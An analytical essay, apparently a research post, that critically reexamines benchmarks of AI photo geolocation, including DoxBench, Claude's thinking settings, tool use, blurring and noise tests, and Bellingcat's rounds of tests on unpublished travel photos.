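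This is fairly good evidence that o3 had no large advantage over GPT-4.1 when it couldn't use tools. It agrees with the DeepGuessr rankings that Alexander cited, where GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the reasoning models. However, it doesn't show that reasoning was useless to o3. The two models differ in training, and GPT-4.1 may know more about how Californian streets look. If so, o3's reasoning could have made up for its weaker knowledge, leaving the totals about equal.

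The rest of the table also suggests that differences between models other than reasoning matter a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 5.9 points, more than two standard errors, but it comes from Google and had different training. QvQ-Max, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 4.6 points below GPT-4.1, also about two standard errors. Neither Llama 4 Maverick nor GPT-4.1 reasons at length, yet Llama 4 Maverick placed only about half as many photos within 564 m, despite answering more of them. That gap is several times the gap between GPT-4.1 and o3.

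### Why GPT-4o has the lowest median error

GPT-4o answered only 58 photos, and 27 of those guesses were within 564 m. Since that is fewer than half, the median error across all 58 must be more than 564 m, so it can't be 0.40 km.

This is probably because the researchers dropped the worst guesses before calculating the distances. An appendix table has the same medians, with a note that they filtered outliers by interquartile range, a rule that discards values far outside the middle half of the results. GPT-4o's median therefore leaves out some of the photos it got badly wrong, as well as those it declined.

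This matters less for most of the models, because a few outliers among several hundred answers hardly change a median, but they can change a mean considerably. One guess of Boston for a photo from Los Angeles is off by about 4,200 km, which alone would add more than 11 km to an average over 362 answers. The mean errors of 14 km for o3 and 15 km for GPT-4.1 would probably be higher if every answer were included. The share within 564 m avoids both problems because it counts every photo.

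### Claude with thinking off and on

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 can answer directly or after written thinking. Comparing these two settings tests the effect of reasoning better than comparing o3 with GPT-4.1, because the model's world knowledge and vision stay the same. The published shares for Claude are consistent with a total of 454 photos, which would be the whole set without the reflection photos. The table gives the results as counts out of 454.

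| Model | Thinking | Guesses allowed | Photos answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Off | 1 | 106 | 9.62 km | 22 |
| Sonnet 4 | On | 1 | 43 | 1.00 km | 15 |
| Sonnet 4 | Off | 3 | 124 | 8.99 km | 28 |
| Sonnet 4 | On | 3 | 55 | 0.62 km | 22 |
| Opus 4 | Off | 1 | 109 | 30.04 km | 24 |
| Opus 4 | On | 1 | 71 | 3.36 km | 22 |
| Opus 4 | Off | 3 | 180 | 9.16 km | 33 |
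| Opus 4 | On | 3 | 185 | 5.49 km | 41 |

With one guess, selection alone could account for the fall in Sonnet's median error. If thinking had changed none of Sonnet's guesses and only made it withhold all but the best 43, the median error would be that of the 22nd best guess. Without thinking, 22 guesses were within 564 m, so this median would be under 564 m, lower than the 1.00 km Sonnet achieved with thinking.

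No model can perfectly identify its best guesses, so this is an extreme case. Thinking may also have improved Sonnet's guesses on the photos it answered in both settings, but the published tables don't compare the settings on those photos alone.

The most informative comparison is Opus with three guesses, because it answered nearly as many photos without thinking (180) as with it (185). With thinking, the median error fell from 9.16 to 5.49 km, and the number of photos within 564 m rose from 33 to 41. Both changes would be expected if thinking helped, but a gain of 8 photos is only about one standard error if the runs are independent, and the two runs may not have answered mostly the same photos. With one guess, Opus answered 38 fewer photos with thinking on and placed 2 fewer within 564 m. The Claude results are compatible with either a modest benefit from thinking or none.

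It is unclear why thinking made Claude answer less often. The model may use some of its thinking to consider whether it should reveal a location. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* argues that models should do something like this, judging from the context whether disclosure is appropriate instead of applying a blanket restriction. A model that did so could answer fewer photos without being any worse at geolocation. But this explanation doesn't fit well with Opus answering slightly more photos with thinking on when it could give three addresses. Some of the missing answers may also be replies in the wrong format.

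### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Luo and colleagues also tried to induce reasoning in models that normally answer straight away, by prompting them to reason about the visual cues before giving an address. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the two Claude models with thinking off. Like the comparison using Claude's thinking setting, this compares each model with itself. It also avoids much of the selection problem, because the researchers reported results separately for photos the model had answered under the plain prompt and photos it had not.

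Among the 350 photos GPT-4.1 had already answered, the share it placed within 564 m of the true location rose from 17.43% to 20.57% with the new prompt, consistent with an increase from 61 photos to 72. The model answered 348 of the 350 with the new prompt, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the gain. Opus improved from 24.47% to 30.85%, consistent with an increase from 23 to 29 of 94 photos. Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.9 percentage points across the four models.

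The researchers don't report how many photos went from miss to hit and how many from hit to miss, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1's gain is more than chance. If 20 photos improved and 9 got worse, the net gain of 11 would be about two standard errors. If 40 improved and 29 got worse, it would be only 1.3. The reduction in average error is weaker evidence. GPT-4.1's mean error fell from 41.55 to 17.80 km, but its median fell only from 7.25 to 6.49 km. Over 350 photos, the drop in the mean amounts to about 8,300 km, and a single guess that moved from Europe to California could account for all of it.

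Goedecke's long prompt didn't help o3, perhaps because o3, unlike GPT-4.1, already lists and compares cues on its own. But the estimates of the prompt's effect on the two models are uncertain enough that the true effect could be the same for both.

The photos that a model had declined under the plain prompt gave these results when the model reasoned step by step:

| Model | Now answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
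|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.00% | 14.55 km | 2.78% |
| GPT-4o | 73.80% | 15.50 km | 11.60% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.02% | 21.27 km | 3.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.71% | 27.31 km | 3.82% |

All four models score zero on these photos under the plain prompt, because the group consists of photos they didn't answer. Any close guess therefore counts as a gain from step-by-step reasoning, even if the model would have made the same guess directly had someone insisted on an answer. A prompt that demands an address without any reasoning would test this, but Luo and colleagues report no such control. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4V named the right country five times as often when the prompt simply required a guess. Most of the gain on declined photos is probably willingness to answer as well. (Luo and colleagues give the average gain as 11.17 points, but the four values in their table average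 only 5.5.)

GPT-4o is the clearest case, as it declined about 390 of the 448 photos under the plain prompt. If it had placed 11.6% of those within 564 m and kept its 27 existing close guesses, its total would be about 72, or 16%, slightly ahead of o3 with the plain prompt. Its low score in the main table therefore reflects its refusals far more than a lack of knowledge or perception.

GPT-4.1 also tended to decline the photos it was worse at locating. With the same step-by-step prompt, it came within 564 m on 20.57% of the photos it had previously answered, but on only 2.78% of those it had declined. This supports the suspicion that much of the fall in Claude's median errors with thinking on came from which photos it answered.

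Selection also affected the step-by-step results for Opus. When it could give three addresses, the step-by-step prompt led it to decline about 30% of the photos it had answered before. The median error over the remaining answers fell from 11.23 to 4.03 km, but the share of the whole group placed within 564 m of the true location fell slightly, from 18.93% to 18.34%.

Luo and colleagues also built a two-stage version of the prompt, called GeoMiner. One model lists the kinds of cue visible in the photo and fills in the details, and another uses this list to reason step by step to an address. With GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, GeoMiner raised the share within 564 m by a further 6.4 points on average for photos the models had already answered, and by 0.4 points for the others. A separate pass to look for cues may help, perhaps because the model finds more of them when it doesn't have to produce an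 address at the same time. But the group of already answered photos is small (GPT-4o's percentages are consistent with only 45 photos), and two passes take more computation.

### Cues in the written reasoning

Luo and colleagues make another argument that the models reason from clues. They asked three people to judge whether the reasoning text behind answers from o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 showed a pattern of using and analysing visual cues, and the people said yes for 98% of the samples. GPT-4o also judged the texts and reached 97.7% agreement.

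This finding concerns what the models write. A model could hardly discuss where a photo was taken without mentioning something in the photo, so almost any relevant text would pass. GPT-4o's instructions contained the response to be judged and a yes-or-no question, with no request to check the cues against the photo. For o3 and o4-mini, the judges probably read summaries of their reasoning. OpenAI doesn't release these models' full chain of thought, and the option that records reasoning in Luo and colleagues' code is called "reasoning_summary".

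The 98% figure also can't explain why some guesses are better than others. Only about 18% of o3's answers in the main test were within 564 m, so if nearly all of its answers discuss cues, most of those that do miss that threshold. A model might also recognise a street at once and then write down cues that fit it. The text would look the same, but the reasoning would have contributed nothing. Testing whether the written cues match the evidence behind a guess takes a different kind of experiment, such as GeoRC.

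The same caution applies to the researchers' count of which cues the models mention. They took 596 outputs in which o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had named the right metropolitan area, and had o4-mini sort the cues into categories, which produced 102. The ten most frequent include regional styles, architecture and vegetation, which a model can see in a shrunken image, and also number plates, street signs and house numbers, which often need finer detail. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models depend on these cues, but the count doesn't show how much each one matters. Nearly every street photo shows some architecture, while only some show a legible sign, so a sign could matter much more when it is present and still appear less often in the count. Hiding cues to see whether the guess changes, as Luo and colleagues did with a small number of images, is a more direct test.

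## DoxBench: o3 with tools, and photos with details removed

In the main DoxBench test, o3 could not crop photos or search the web, and it did about as well as GPT-4.1. Luo and colleagues also ran o3 with tools on two smaller sets of photos, which gives some evidence about the effects of zoom and retrieval. In other tests, they blurred, covered or degraded parts of photos to see how much the models' guesses depended on them.

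### A rerun of the photos o3 had missed

Luo and colleagues collected photos for which the API version of o3 had guessed a location more than 30 km off or given no usable address. They drew a random sample of these from each of their three risk levels and gave them to o3 again in ChatGPT's web interface, where it could zoom and search. They report sampling 10 photos per level, or 30 in total, but the published percentages fit a total of 33.

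| | API, one guess | ChatGPT, one guess | API, three guesses | ChatGPT, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos answered | 28 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| Mean error | 168.71 km | 42.88 km | 72.11 km | 32.92 km |
| Median error | 64.19 km | 26.72 km | 41.98 km | 17.24 km |
| Right neighbourhood | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Right street | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Every figure improved, and Luo and colleagues conclude that tools make o3 significantly better at reasoning from fine-grained clues. But they chose these photos because o3 had failed on them, and results on such photos tend to improve on a second attempt, with or without tools, because of regression to the mean. A failure partly reflects bad luck as well as the photo's difficulty, and the bad luck often doesn't repeat.

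Suppose a model without tools tries 100 photos. It always misses 20 of them, misses another 20 half the time and never misses the other 60. A miss is 100 km off and a hit is 5 km off. On the first run, the model misses about 30 photos, the 20 impossible ones and 10 of the uncertain ones. If an experimenter reruns only those 30 and changes nothing, the model misses the 20 again but only about 5 of the other 10, so the mean error on those 30 falls from 100 km to about 84 km. The model hasn't improved, because it would also miss about 5 of the uncertain photos it got right the first time, but the experimenter didn't rerun those.

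The size of the effect depends on how much the model's answers vary between runs. If it had a 50% chance of missing each of 60 photos and never missed the other 40, it would again miss about 30 on the first run. Rerunning those 30 would halve the misses and cut the mean error to about 53 km.

We don't know how much o3's answers to the DoxBench photos vary between attempts, although OpenAI acknowledged that repeated attempts at a problem can go differently. Luo and colleagues say they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 so that results would be repeatable. But even if the API version gave the same unlucky answer every time, ChatGPT gives the model different instructions, so o3 could still answer differently there.

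The table also lists one correct street for the API version. A guess more than 30 km off can't be on the right street, so either the sample included a photo on which the API version had not failed, or the column comes from a different API run. A second API run would make the comparison much fairer, but Luo and colleagues don't describe one.

A few photos may account for much of the fall in mean error. Judging by the percentages, two of the API version's guesses were probably outside California and none of ChatGPT's were. If each of the two was about 1,500 km off, roughly the distance from Los Angeles to Seattle, they would account for about 110 km of the 169 km mean. The researchers may also have dropped more outliers from the ChatGPT run. o3 answered all 33 photos in that run, but the share it placed in the right metropolitan area, 60.71%, fits 17 out of 28, which would mean five answers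 were dropped. In the API run, o3 answered 28 photos and the corresponding share fits 15 out of 27, which would mean one was dropped.

The number of correct neighbourhoods is better evidence, because regression to the mean can bring a model back towards its usual accuracy but not normally past it. In the main test, o3 found the right neighbourhood for 71 of 448 photos, or 16%. At that rate it would find about 5 among 33 average photos, and probably fewer among these, which were harder than average. ChatGPT found 9. With an expected count of 5, chance would produce 9 or more about 7% of the time, so the web version probably had some advantage, but the evidence is far from conclusive. The fall in median error doesn't strengthen it. At 26.72 km, the median was still well above o3's 5.46 km in the main test, so regression to the mean could explain much or all of the fall.

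With three guesses and no tools, o3 found no correct neighbourhood. If these runs used the same photos, this result would suggest that a second attempt without tools gains little at that level. However, if Luo and colleagues picked these photos separately because all three guesses had failed, the lack of correct answers follows from that selection.

Even if the web version was better, we couldn't tell why, because it added zoom, search and the rest of ChatGPT all at once. o3 may have cropped a house number or looked up a shop. It may also have been more willing to guess, since it answered five photos that it had left unanswered through the API. Willison found that ChatGPT can also pass on the user's rough location, which would help if the test was run from California. Running the API version again on the same photos would have measured the regression to the mean. Switching off search in ChatGPT,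 as Patterson did, would have separated the effect of zoom from that of search.

### Fifty Street View photos

Luo and colleagues also compared o3 with and without tools on 50 Google Street View photos that they had not selected for o3's failures. The photos came from large American cities such as New York and Boston and smaller ones such as Columbus. They looked for scenes that showed people together with private details, and paired each photo with one of four differently worded prompts.

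o3 answered every photo in both settings, so refusals can't distort the comparison. With tools it placed 17 of the 50 photos within 564 m (34%), and without tools it placed 8 (16%). Its median error fell from 6.42 to 1.09 km and its mean error from 8.09 to 3.06 km. GPT-5, without tools, placed 11 photos within 564 m, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 7.

If the two o3 runs were independent samples, the gap of 18 percentage points would be about two standard errors, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 points. Comparing the results photo by photo might narrow that range. The comparison is still the best evidence in DoxBench that tools improve o3's guesses, because both runs used the same photos, which were not chosen for being failures.

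The result is much weaker evidence about zoom, and can't count as a measurement of it, because the paper doesn't establish whether o3 could crop the photos. The only tool mentioned in the description of the experiment is "the internet search tool", and the table of results has only "with tools". o3 probably had search alone if the researchers ran this test through the API, but it could also crop if they used ChatGPT, as they did for their published example conversations.

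Search could plausibly produce a gain like this. Without tools, half of o3's guesses were within 6.42 km, so it usually had the right city but not the street. Looking up the name of a visible shop or school can identify the street. Zooming may also have revealed less detail here than in the iPhone photos. If the researchers saved the Street View scenes as screenshots, the files contained far fewer pixels. In Patterson's match, o3 guessed nearly as well without search, but he reran only two rounds.

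### Blurred and covered cues

The blurring test is more directly relevant to fine perception. Luo and colleagues blurred location cues by hand and ran three models on the original and blurred photos. They don't state how many photos they used, but nearly all the percentages are consistent with a set of 20 photos.

| Model | Within 564 m, before | Within 564 m, after | Median error, before | Median error, after |
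|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.37% | 6.67% | 0.24 km | 5.72 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.00% | 0.00% | 1.34 km | 3.74 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.00% | 25.00% | 1.03 km | 1.62 km |

After the blurring, o3's hits fell from 9 photos to 1, GPT-4.1's from 3 to none and Gemini's from 10 to 5. o3's 6.67% appears to be 1 of the 15 photos it still answered, which would be 5% of all 20. In a sample this small, the changes for GPT-4.1 and Gemini could be chance, but o3's drop is less likely to be. All three median errors stayed below 6 km, so when the models answered, they usually still had the right city. But o3 and GPT-4.1 also answered fewer photos, and may have declined the ones they found hardest.

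Before any blurring, o3 placed 47% of these photos within 564 m, against 15% of all DoxBench photos, and Gemini placed 50% against 20%. GPT-4.1 did about as well on them as on the whole dataset. Perhaps the researchers picked photos with prominent signs and house numbers, which the two reasoning models used better than GPT-4.1 did. Or they may have picked photos that o3 and Gemini had already placed well. In that case, regression to the mean would have lowered both models' scores on a second run even without the blurring. If o3's successes had been pure luck, it would have placed only about 3 photos out of 20 on a rerun, which is not clearly different from 1. That assumption is extreme, though, because a legible street sign makes a photo easier to place on every run.

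The test shows that models which place a photo on the right street often depend on a few specific cues. Those cues may not have been small, since blurring makes a large shop sign as useless as a little one. The test also doesn't show that zooming would recover details, because blurring a detail changes a guess only if the model could already make it out. If o3 had no tools in this test, as in the main one, it had read the cues in the shrunken photo. Zoom helps with cues that become illegible when the photo shrinks, and blurring those would have made little difference to o3's guesses.

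Luo and colleagues also covered cues in individual photos and showed them to o3 in ChatGPT. In one photo, o3 identified the Dushu Lake Christian Church in Suzhou, China. When the researchers covered the church's stainless-steel cross, o3 named only the city, which it inferred from the water and skyline. They report several such losses of precision but give no count. In another photo, taken in Cleveland, o3 still found the place from the waterfront and railway tracks after they covered the main cue. These cases are consistent with the blurring test results. However, they concern distinctive cues more than fine ones, and o3 could search the web, so covering the cross may have removed something it could look up.

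In one further example, the researchers gave o3 an extra image instead of removing details. They used two frames from a video they had recorded from a fixed position in Los Angeles. Given each frame separately, o3 was 3.2 km and 2.6 km off, but given both, it found the exact address. A second frame can confirm a detail or reveal one that the first didn't show. But this was a single address, and o3 might have found it on another attempt with one frame.

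### Noise and misread street names

In a larger test, Luo and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which randomly changes the value of each pixel, to 50 photos from each risk level. They varied the noise's strength from 0.1 to 1.0 and gave the noisy photos to o3. At 0.5, o3's guesses became clearly worse on photos of homes but hardly changed on photos of people in public places. At 0.9, they became much worse at every risk level. The effect fluctuated, however, and at 1.0 it levelled off or even reversed.

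Three of the photos suggest why the effect was so uneven. One showed street signs for Edgewood and Norwood. With noise at 0.5, o3 read them as Englewood and Dogwood, which made its guess less accurate. With more noise, its guess regained some accuracy because o3 stopped using the text and turned to other cues. In another photo, o3 relied on the markings of a local waste-collection service, and it could no longer locate the photo with noise at 0.4 or above. It could easily locate a photo of a distinctive rock formation even at 1.0.

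Large shapes may have survived the noise partly because the system shrinks photos. OpenAI's scaling turns each block of about 16 pixels in a 12-megapixel photo into one pixel. If it averages them, independent noise falls by a factor of about four, from 0.5 to roughly 0.13. The outline of a cliff is still hundreds of pixels wide after shrinking, so this much noise doesn't hide it. But the letters on a distant sign may be only a few pixels wide, so even weak noise can make one letter look like another.

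The Edgewood photo also shows that a misread name can be worse than an illegible one. If ordinary shrinking causes similar errors, a crop could help by correcting a false lead as well as by providing a new cue. The noise test can't measure how often that happens, because the noise damages the file itself and enlarging a noisy sign doesn't restore the original letters.

In an experiment with five photos, a different kind of noise spoiled both the models' location guesses and their reading of details, which connects the two more closely. The researchers had computed this noise to make another model, MiniGPT-4, refuse to answer. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed all five photos within 564 m and o3 placed two. With it, neither model placed any. The researchers also asked visual questions about five photos, such as what a road sign said or how many street lights there were, and with the noise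 both models got all five wrong. However, this noise is designed to mislead a model and may have disturbed much more than fine perception. o3's median error rose from 0.31 to 37 km on the photos it answered, so its guesses often missed the right part of the region as well as the street.

### Locations visible in reflections

In DoxBench's reflection photos, the main cues are reflected in surfaces such as a window or the side of a car. Reflections are mirrored, often small and sometimes curved, so reading them is a hard test of perception. On average, the reasoning models placed only 3.54% of these photos within 564 m of the true location. Luo and colleagues report 46 reflection photos, but the published scores are consistent with 44.

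| Model | Median error | Mean error | Right neighbourhood | Right street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.71 km | 11.57 km | 6 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 8.69 km | 23.77 km | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.83 km | 25.26 km | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.44 km | 34.27 km | 4 | 1 |
| QvQ-Max | 51.87 km | 162.03 km | 3 | 0 |

o3's median error is less than a fifth of GPT-4.1's, a much larger gap than in the main test. But the two medians cover different photos. Working back from the GLARE scores, o3 answered 32 photos and GPT-4.1 answered 37. If GPT-4.1 had withheld its five worst guesses, its median would have moved from its 19th-best guess to the midpoint between its 16th and 17th. That would close the gap only if its errors rose steeply at about that point. They may have done so, since guesses in the right part of a city and guesses in the wrong city can form two separate clusters. Over all the photos, o3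 found just two more neighbourhoods than GPT-4.1 and one more street.

Luo and colleagues suggest that o3 and Gemini have attention mechanisms that pick out reflective regions and can correct the distortion, but they didn't test this. o3's lead could come from better vision or from its reasoning about what the reflection shows. It can't come from zoom if this test used the same tool-free setup as the main one. Long reasoning isn't enough by itself, because QvQ-Max also reasons at length and its median error was almost twice GPT-4.1's.

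In a separate example from ChatGPT, o3 examined a reflection on the sensor of a driverless Waymo car. It recognised the towers of Century City, a district of Los Angeles, and wrote that further zooming might help. Cropping may have helped here, but the researchers show no run of the same photo without it.

### Changing the resolution and keeping the model

Giving one model the same photos at several resolutions is a better way to measure the value of small details. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports such a test outside geolocation. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 66.6% and 68.0% at every resolution from 100% down to 40%, but 56.5% at 20%. A smaller version of the model scored 59.0% at full resolution, 55.8% at 40%, 44.1% at 20% and 25.2% at 10%. Lower resolution seems to do little harm until the details a question depends on become illegible.

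o3 receives a large phone photo at about 25% of its original width, which would be in the steep part of that curve. But the curve can't simply carry over to geolocation, because the threshold depends on how large the originals are and how small the useful details are. It probably also differs between cues. A number plate becomes illegible long before the shape of a hill does, so street-level accuracy should fall at a higher resolution than country-level accuracy.

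*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) also identifies shrinking as a major source of errors in models that read images, and describes a second problem it calls attention dilution. When the researchers surrounded an image with blank space and left its contents unchanged, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B spread its attention over the blank regions and performed worse. Cropping removes a detail's surroundings as well as enlarging it, so it could help even a model that already receives the photo at full size, though a newer and larger model may suffer less from attention dilution.

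*Know When to Zoom* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a crop adds. It tests seven recent models on questions about images, and one of its methods cuts a photo into as many as nine tiles. With real photos, tiling raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. Zooming in two steps did at least as well on Gemini, with about 40% as many image tokens.

Newer Claude models shrink a large image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels. In a phone photo 4,032 pixels wide, this would reduce the 160-pixel shop sign to 102 pixels. In a tile a third as wide as the photo, the sign would keep its full 160. With tiling, the model doesn't have to choose where to look, so a gain depends less on planning than a gain from a zoom tool might. But the test uses general questions about photos, many of which may depend on one small object. In geolocation, a photo usually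 offers several cues, and a model may find the city without reading any of the small ones.

The same method would work on DoxBench. An experimenter could give one model every photo at full, half and quarter size, and again split into tiles, with search off and an answer required. If illegible signs limit the model's accuracy, the share of photos located within 564 m should rise with resolution, while the share within 25 km should change much less. If neither changes, the model either gets enough information from the larger cues or can't use the small ones.

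## Bellingcat: three rounds of tests on unpublished photos

DoxBench's photos come almost entirely from Californian cities, so they are little help in judging whether a model can find the right country. Bellingcat's investigators tested AI models on their own photos from around the world in June 2025, August 2025 and October 2026. The tests were meant to find the best tool for an investigator, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning and zoom. Two comparisons come closer to isolating a cause, one between two effort settings of the same OpenAI model and the other between two Google products that run on related models.

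### Why it matters that nobody had published the photos

A model can locate a published photo without working out the place from what the photo shows. It may remember the place from a captioned copy in its training data or, if it can search, find the page where the photo appeared through a reverse image search. Neither is possible with a photo that has never been online. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues call such images closed-world data in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* and note that researchers rarely evaluate models on them.

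Using unpublished photos prevents a model from recalling or looking up the exact photo, but it can still use memory and search to find the right location. Thousands of tourists may have photographed the same hotel, so a model could know the building from training or find another picture of it online.

A photo also loses this advantage once someone publishes it. Bellingcat showed five of its 25 test photos in its June 2025 article, so it had to drop them from the August round.

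### June 2025: 20 models and Google Lens

According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), Bellingcat gave 25 travel photos to 20 language models, for a total of 500 trials. Bellingcat used Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, as a control. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside. *Saturday OSINT Special!*, an online summary of Bellingcat's article, gives the prompt as "Where was this photo taken?"

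Three OpenAI reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, did better than Lens, and the other models did worse. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a repost of Bellingcat's August article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, calls o4-mini-high the clear winner of the June round. But The Map Room notes that the few ChatGPT models ahead of Lens did not beat it by much. (In their 2026 article, Postma and Ramalho call the June winner "GPT 4o-mini". That is the name of an older model that doesn't reason at length, and the 2025 report names o4-mini-high.)

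Lens searches the web for pictures that resemble the photo. With an unpublished photo, it can help only by finding another picture of the same or a similar place. It still beat most of the chatbots, so in mid-2025 matching pictures was usually more effective than a chatbot's knowledge and reasoning.

All the non-reasoning models did worse than Lens, but long reasoning wasn't enough to beat it. Bellingcat probably tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Deep Research mode in June, because it wasn't among the four models added to the original 20 in August. If so, it did worse than Lens, even though it reasons at length and runs many web searches before it answers. The three models that beat Lens could also crop photos in their chain of thought, which fits the idea that zoom helped. However, all three came from OpenAI, which may have trained them on more geolocation tasks than its competitors used.

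The difference between o4-mini and o4-mini-high is more informative because they are the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. They have the same world knowledge and vision, and in ChatGPT they had the same tools. The higher-effort version, o4-mini-high, came first. It even beat o3, which had placed slightly more photos within 564 m than o4-mini on DoxBench, where neither had tools. This suggests that more reasoning helped, but it doesn't show how. A model that reasons for longer can also crop and search more, so the extra effort could have improved perception or retrieval as well as deliberation.

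The sample is also small. On the ten-point scale that Bellingcat used in August, a model's average rises by 0.32 points if one answer out of 25 goes from 2 points to 10. That could easily change the order of two models with similar averages.

*Saturday OSINT Special!* adds that the OpenAI models' advantage over Lens was greatest in urban scenes, and that rural ones remained difficult. Cities have more signs to enlarge and more businesses to look up, but they also appear in more training photos, so the pattern fits either explanation. The same summary highlights a scene in the foothills of the Swiss Jura, near Zürich, that only o4-mini could place. One success among 20 models is weak evidence of skill. If each model had an independent 5% chance of a lucky guess, exactly one would place the photo correctly about 38% of the time.

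### August 2025: GPT-5 falls behind an older model

Two months later, Bellingcat used the remaining 20 photos and added GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking, Grok 4 and Google's AI Mode. OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, so the o4-mini-high results probably came from June. The investigators scored each response from 0, for no attempt to identify the place, to 10, for a correct and specific answer such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark.

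Google AI Mode came first. Grok 4 scored marginally higher on average than Grok 3, though some of its answers were worse, and it was less accurate than older Gemini and GPT models. GIJN describes GPT-5 as a considerable downgrade from o4-mini-high, even in its Thinking and Pro modes. For a photo of a city street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high had named the correct street, while GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country.

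There is less evidence on GPT-5 Pro, because Bellingcat tested it on only five of the hardest photos. It did no better on these than o4-mini-high. If the investigators judged difficulty by how badly earlier models had done, this selection would have put o4-mini-high at a disadvantage, making GPT-5 Pro's failure to beat it slightly stronger evidence against GPT-5 Pro. But with five photos, one lucky guess by either model could reverse the result.

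AI Mode also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, although both run on versions of Gemini 2.5. The two probably share much of their world knowledge, and Deep Research usually takes far longer to answer, so AI Mode's advantage seems more likely to come from retrieval than from knowledge or longer reasoning. AI Mode is part of Google Search and is connected to Google Lens, which by itself had beaten most of the chatbots in June. A language model that can use image search results may well do better than either alone. This is a guess, because Bellingcat compared finished products and did not test AI Mode with image search switched off. AI Mode's version of Gemini 2.5 may also differ from the Pro model in ways that matter for photos.

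### The Ferris wheel at Noordwijk

Test 25 was a photo of a hotel on the shore in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. In June, most models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI named the right country but not the town. Many placed it in Scheveningen, a better-known resort about 17 km down the coast that also has a Ferris wheel. In August, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed it on a beach in France. AI Mode was the only model in either round to name Noordwijk.

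The models detected the wheel, and most of them identified the beach as Dutch, so poor image recognition doesn't explain the Scheveningen answers. The wheel at Scheveningen stands on a pier, while the one in the photo stands among dunes. Reasoning about this difference could have ruled Scheveningen out, but most models didn't correct their first association. Either they didn't compare the two settings, or they didn't have enough information about the Scheveningen wheel to do so.

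Ruling out Scheveningen would not have been enough to identify Noordwijk. A model would also have needed to know the hotel or find another picture of it, and AI Mode was well placed to find one. AI Mode could also have been lucky, as o4-mini was in the Jura. It ranked first overall, but that ranking is based on 20 photos.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a related failure, in which Grok mistook a photo from Spain for one of floods in Venice because other clues pointed to Europe. Once a model in that experiment had drawn a wrong conclusion, it often based its next steps on that error, so longer reasoning could make a wrong answer more elaborate without making it more accurate.

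Both wrong answers would have scored well under the GeoGuessr formula. A guess of Scheveningen would score about 4,940 out of 5,000 points, and a guess in northern France, 300 km from the correct location, would score about 4,090.

### Why a newer reasoning model could do worse

GPT-5 Thinking writes a long chain of thought and, like o4-mini-high, could crop photos and search the web in ChatGPT. The August result suggests that these abilities don't guarantee an improvement over an older model. It doesn't show that they are useless, because the two models may have used them to very different extents.

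GPT-5 Thinking may have done worse than o4-mini-high because it used less reasoning effort. Bellingcat ran o4-mini at its high setting, and used GPT-5 and its Thinking mode through the standard Plus subscription. GIJN notes that GPT-5 answered faster and seemed to sacrifice accuracy. If GPT-5 Thinking also spent less time on each photo, or made fewer crops and searches, its weaker result would be evidence that effort matters. However, GPT-5 Pro, which is meant to think for longer, did no better than o4-mini-high. That counts against this explanation, but the comparison covers only five photos.

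OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 less on geolocation, which would fit o3's lead over newer models in Goedecke's benchmark. On DoxBench without tools, however, GPT-5 located more photos to within 564 m than o4-mini did, though only because it answered more often. Each model came within that distance on about 22% of the photos it answered. So GPT-5 had not become worse at locating Californian streets. It may have become worse at locating other parts of the world, or the weakness Bellingcat found may have come from how ChatGPT ran the model.

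The question "Where was this photo taken?" doesn't specify how precise the answer should be. A model whose best guess is Noordwijk can safely answer "the Dutch coast", which is true but can't earn 10 points on Bellingcat's scale. A model that tends to give short or cautious answers would therefore score lower without being any worse at geolocation. This can't explain why GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country, but it could affect the average scores.

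A small lead could also be luck. If the difference between two models' scores varies from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average difference over 20 photos has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could easily produce a lead of less than about 1.3 points.

### October 2026: 52 harder photos and a single pair of coordinates

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos, which prompted Bellingcat to run a third round. Postma and Ramalho used 52 photos that had never been online, many of them harder than the earlier ones, and asked for one set of coordinates per photo. This removes much of the ambiguity of the earlier question, because a model can't just name a country and nobody has to judge how specific its answer is.

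Bellingcat tested Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi models, along with GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoCLIP, a specialised model that doesn't generate text. It ranked the results by average GeoGuessr score and by average score on its own logarithmic scale from 0 to 100.

The two rankings can differ a great deal. Suppose one model misses every photo by 20 km, while another misses half of them by 200 m and the other half by 2,000 km. The first model averages about 4,930 GeoGuessr points and the second about 3,150. On the simple logarithmic score, log₁₀(20,000/d), both average exactly 3. An investigator who can check each guess against satellite images might prefer the second model, because half of its guesses are only 200 m off.

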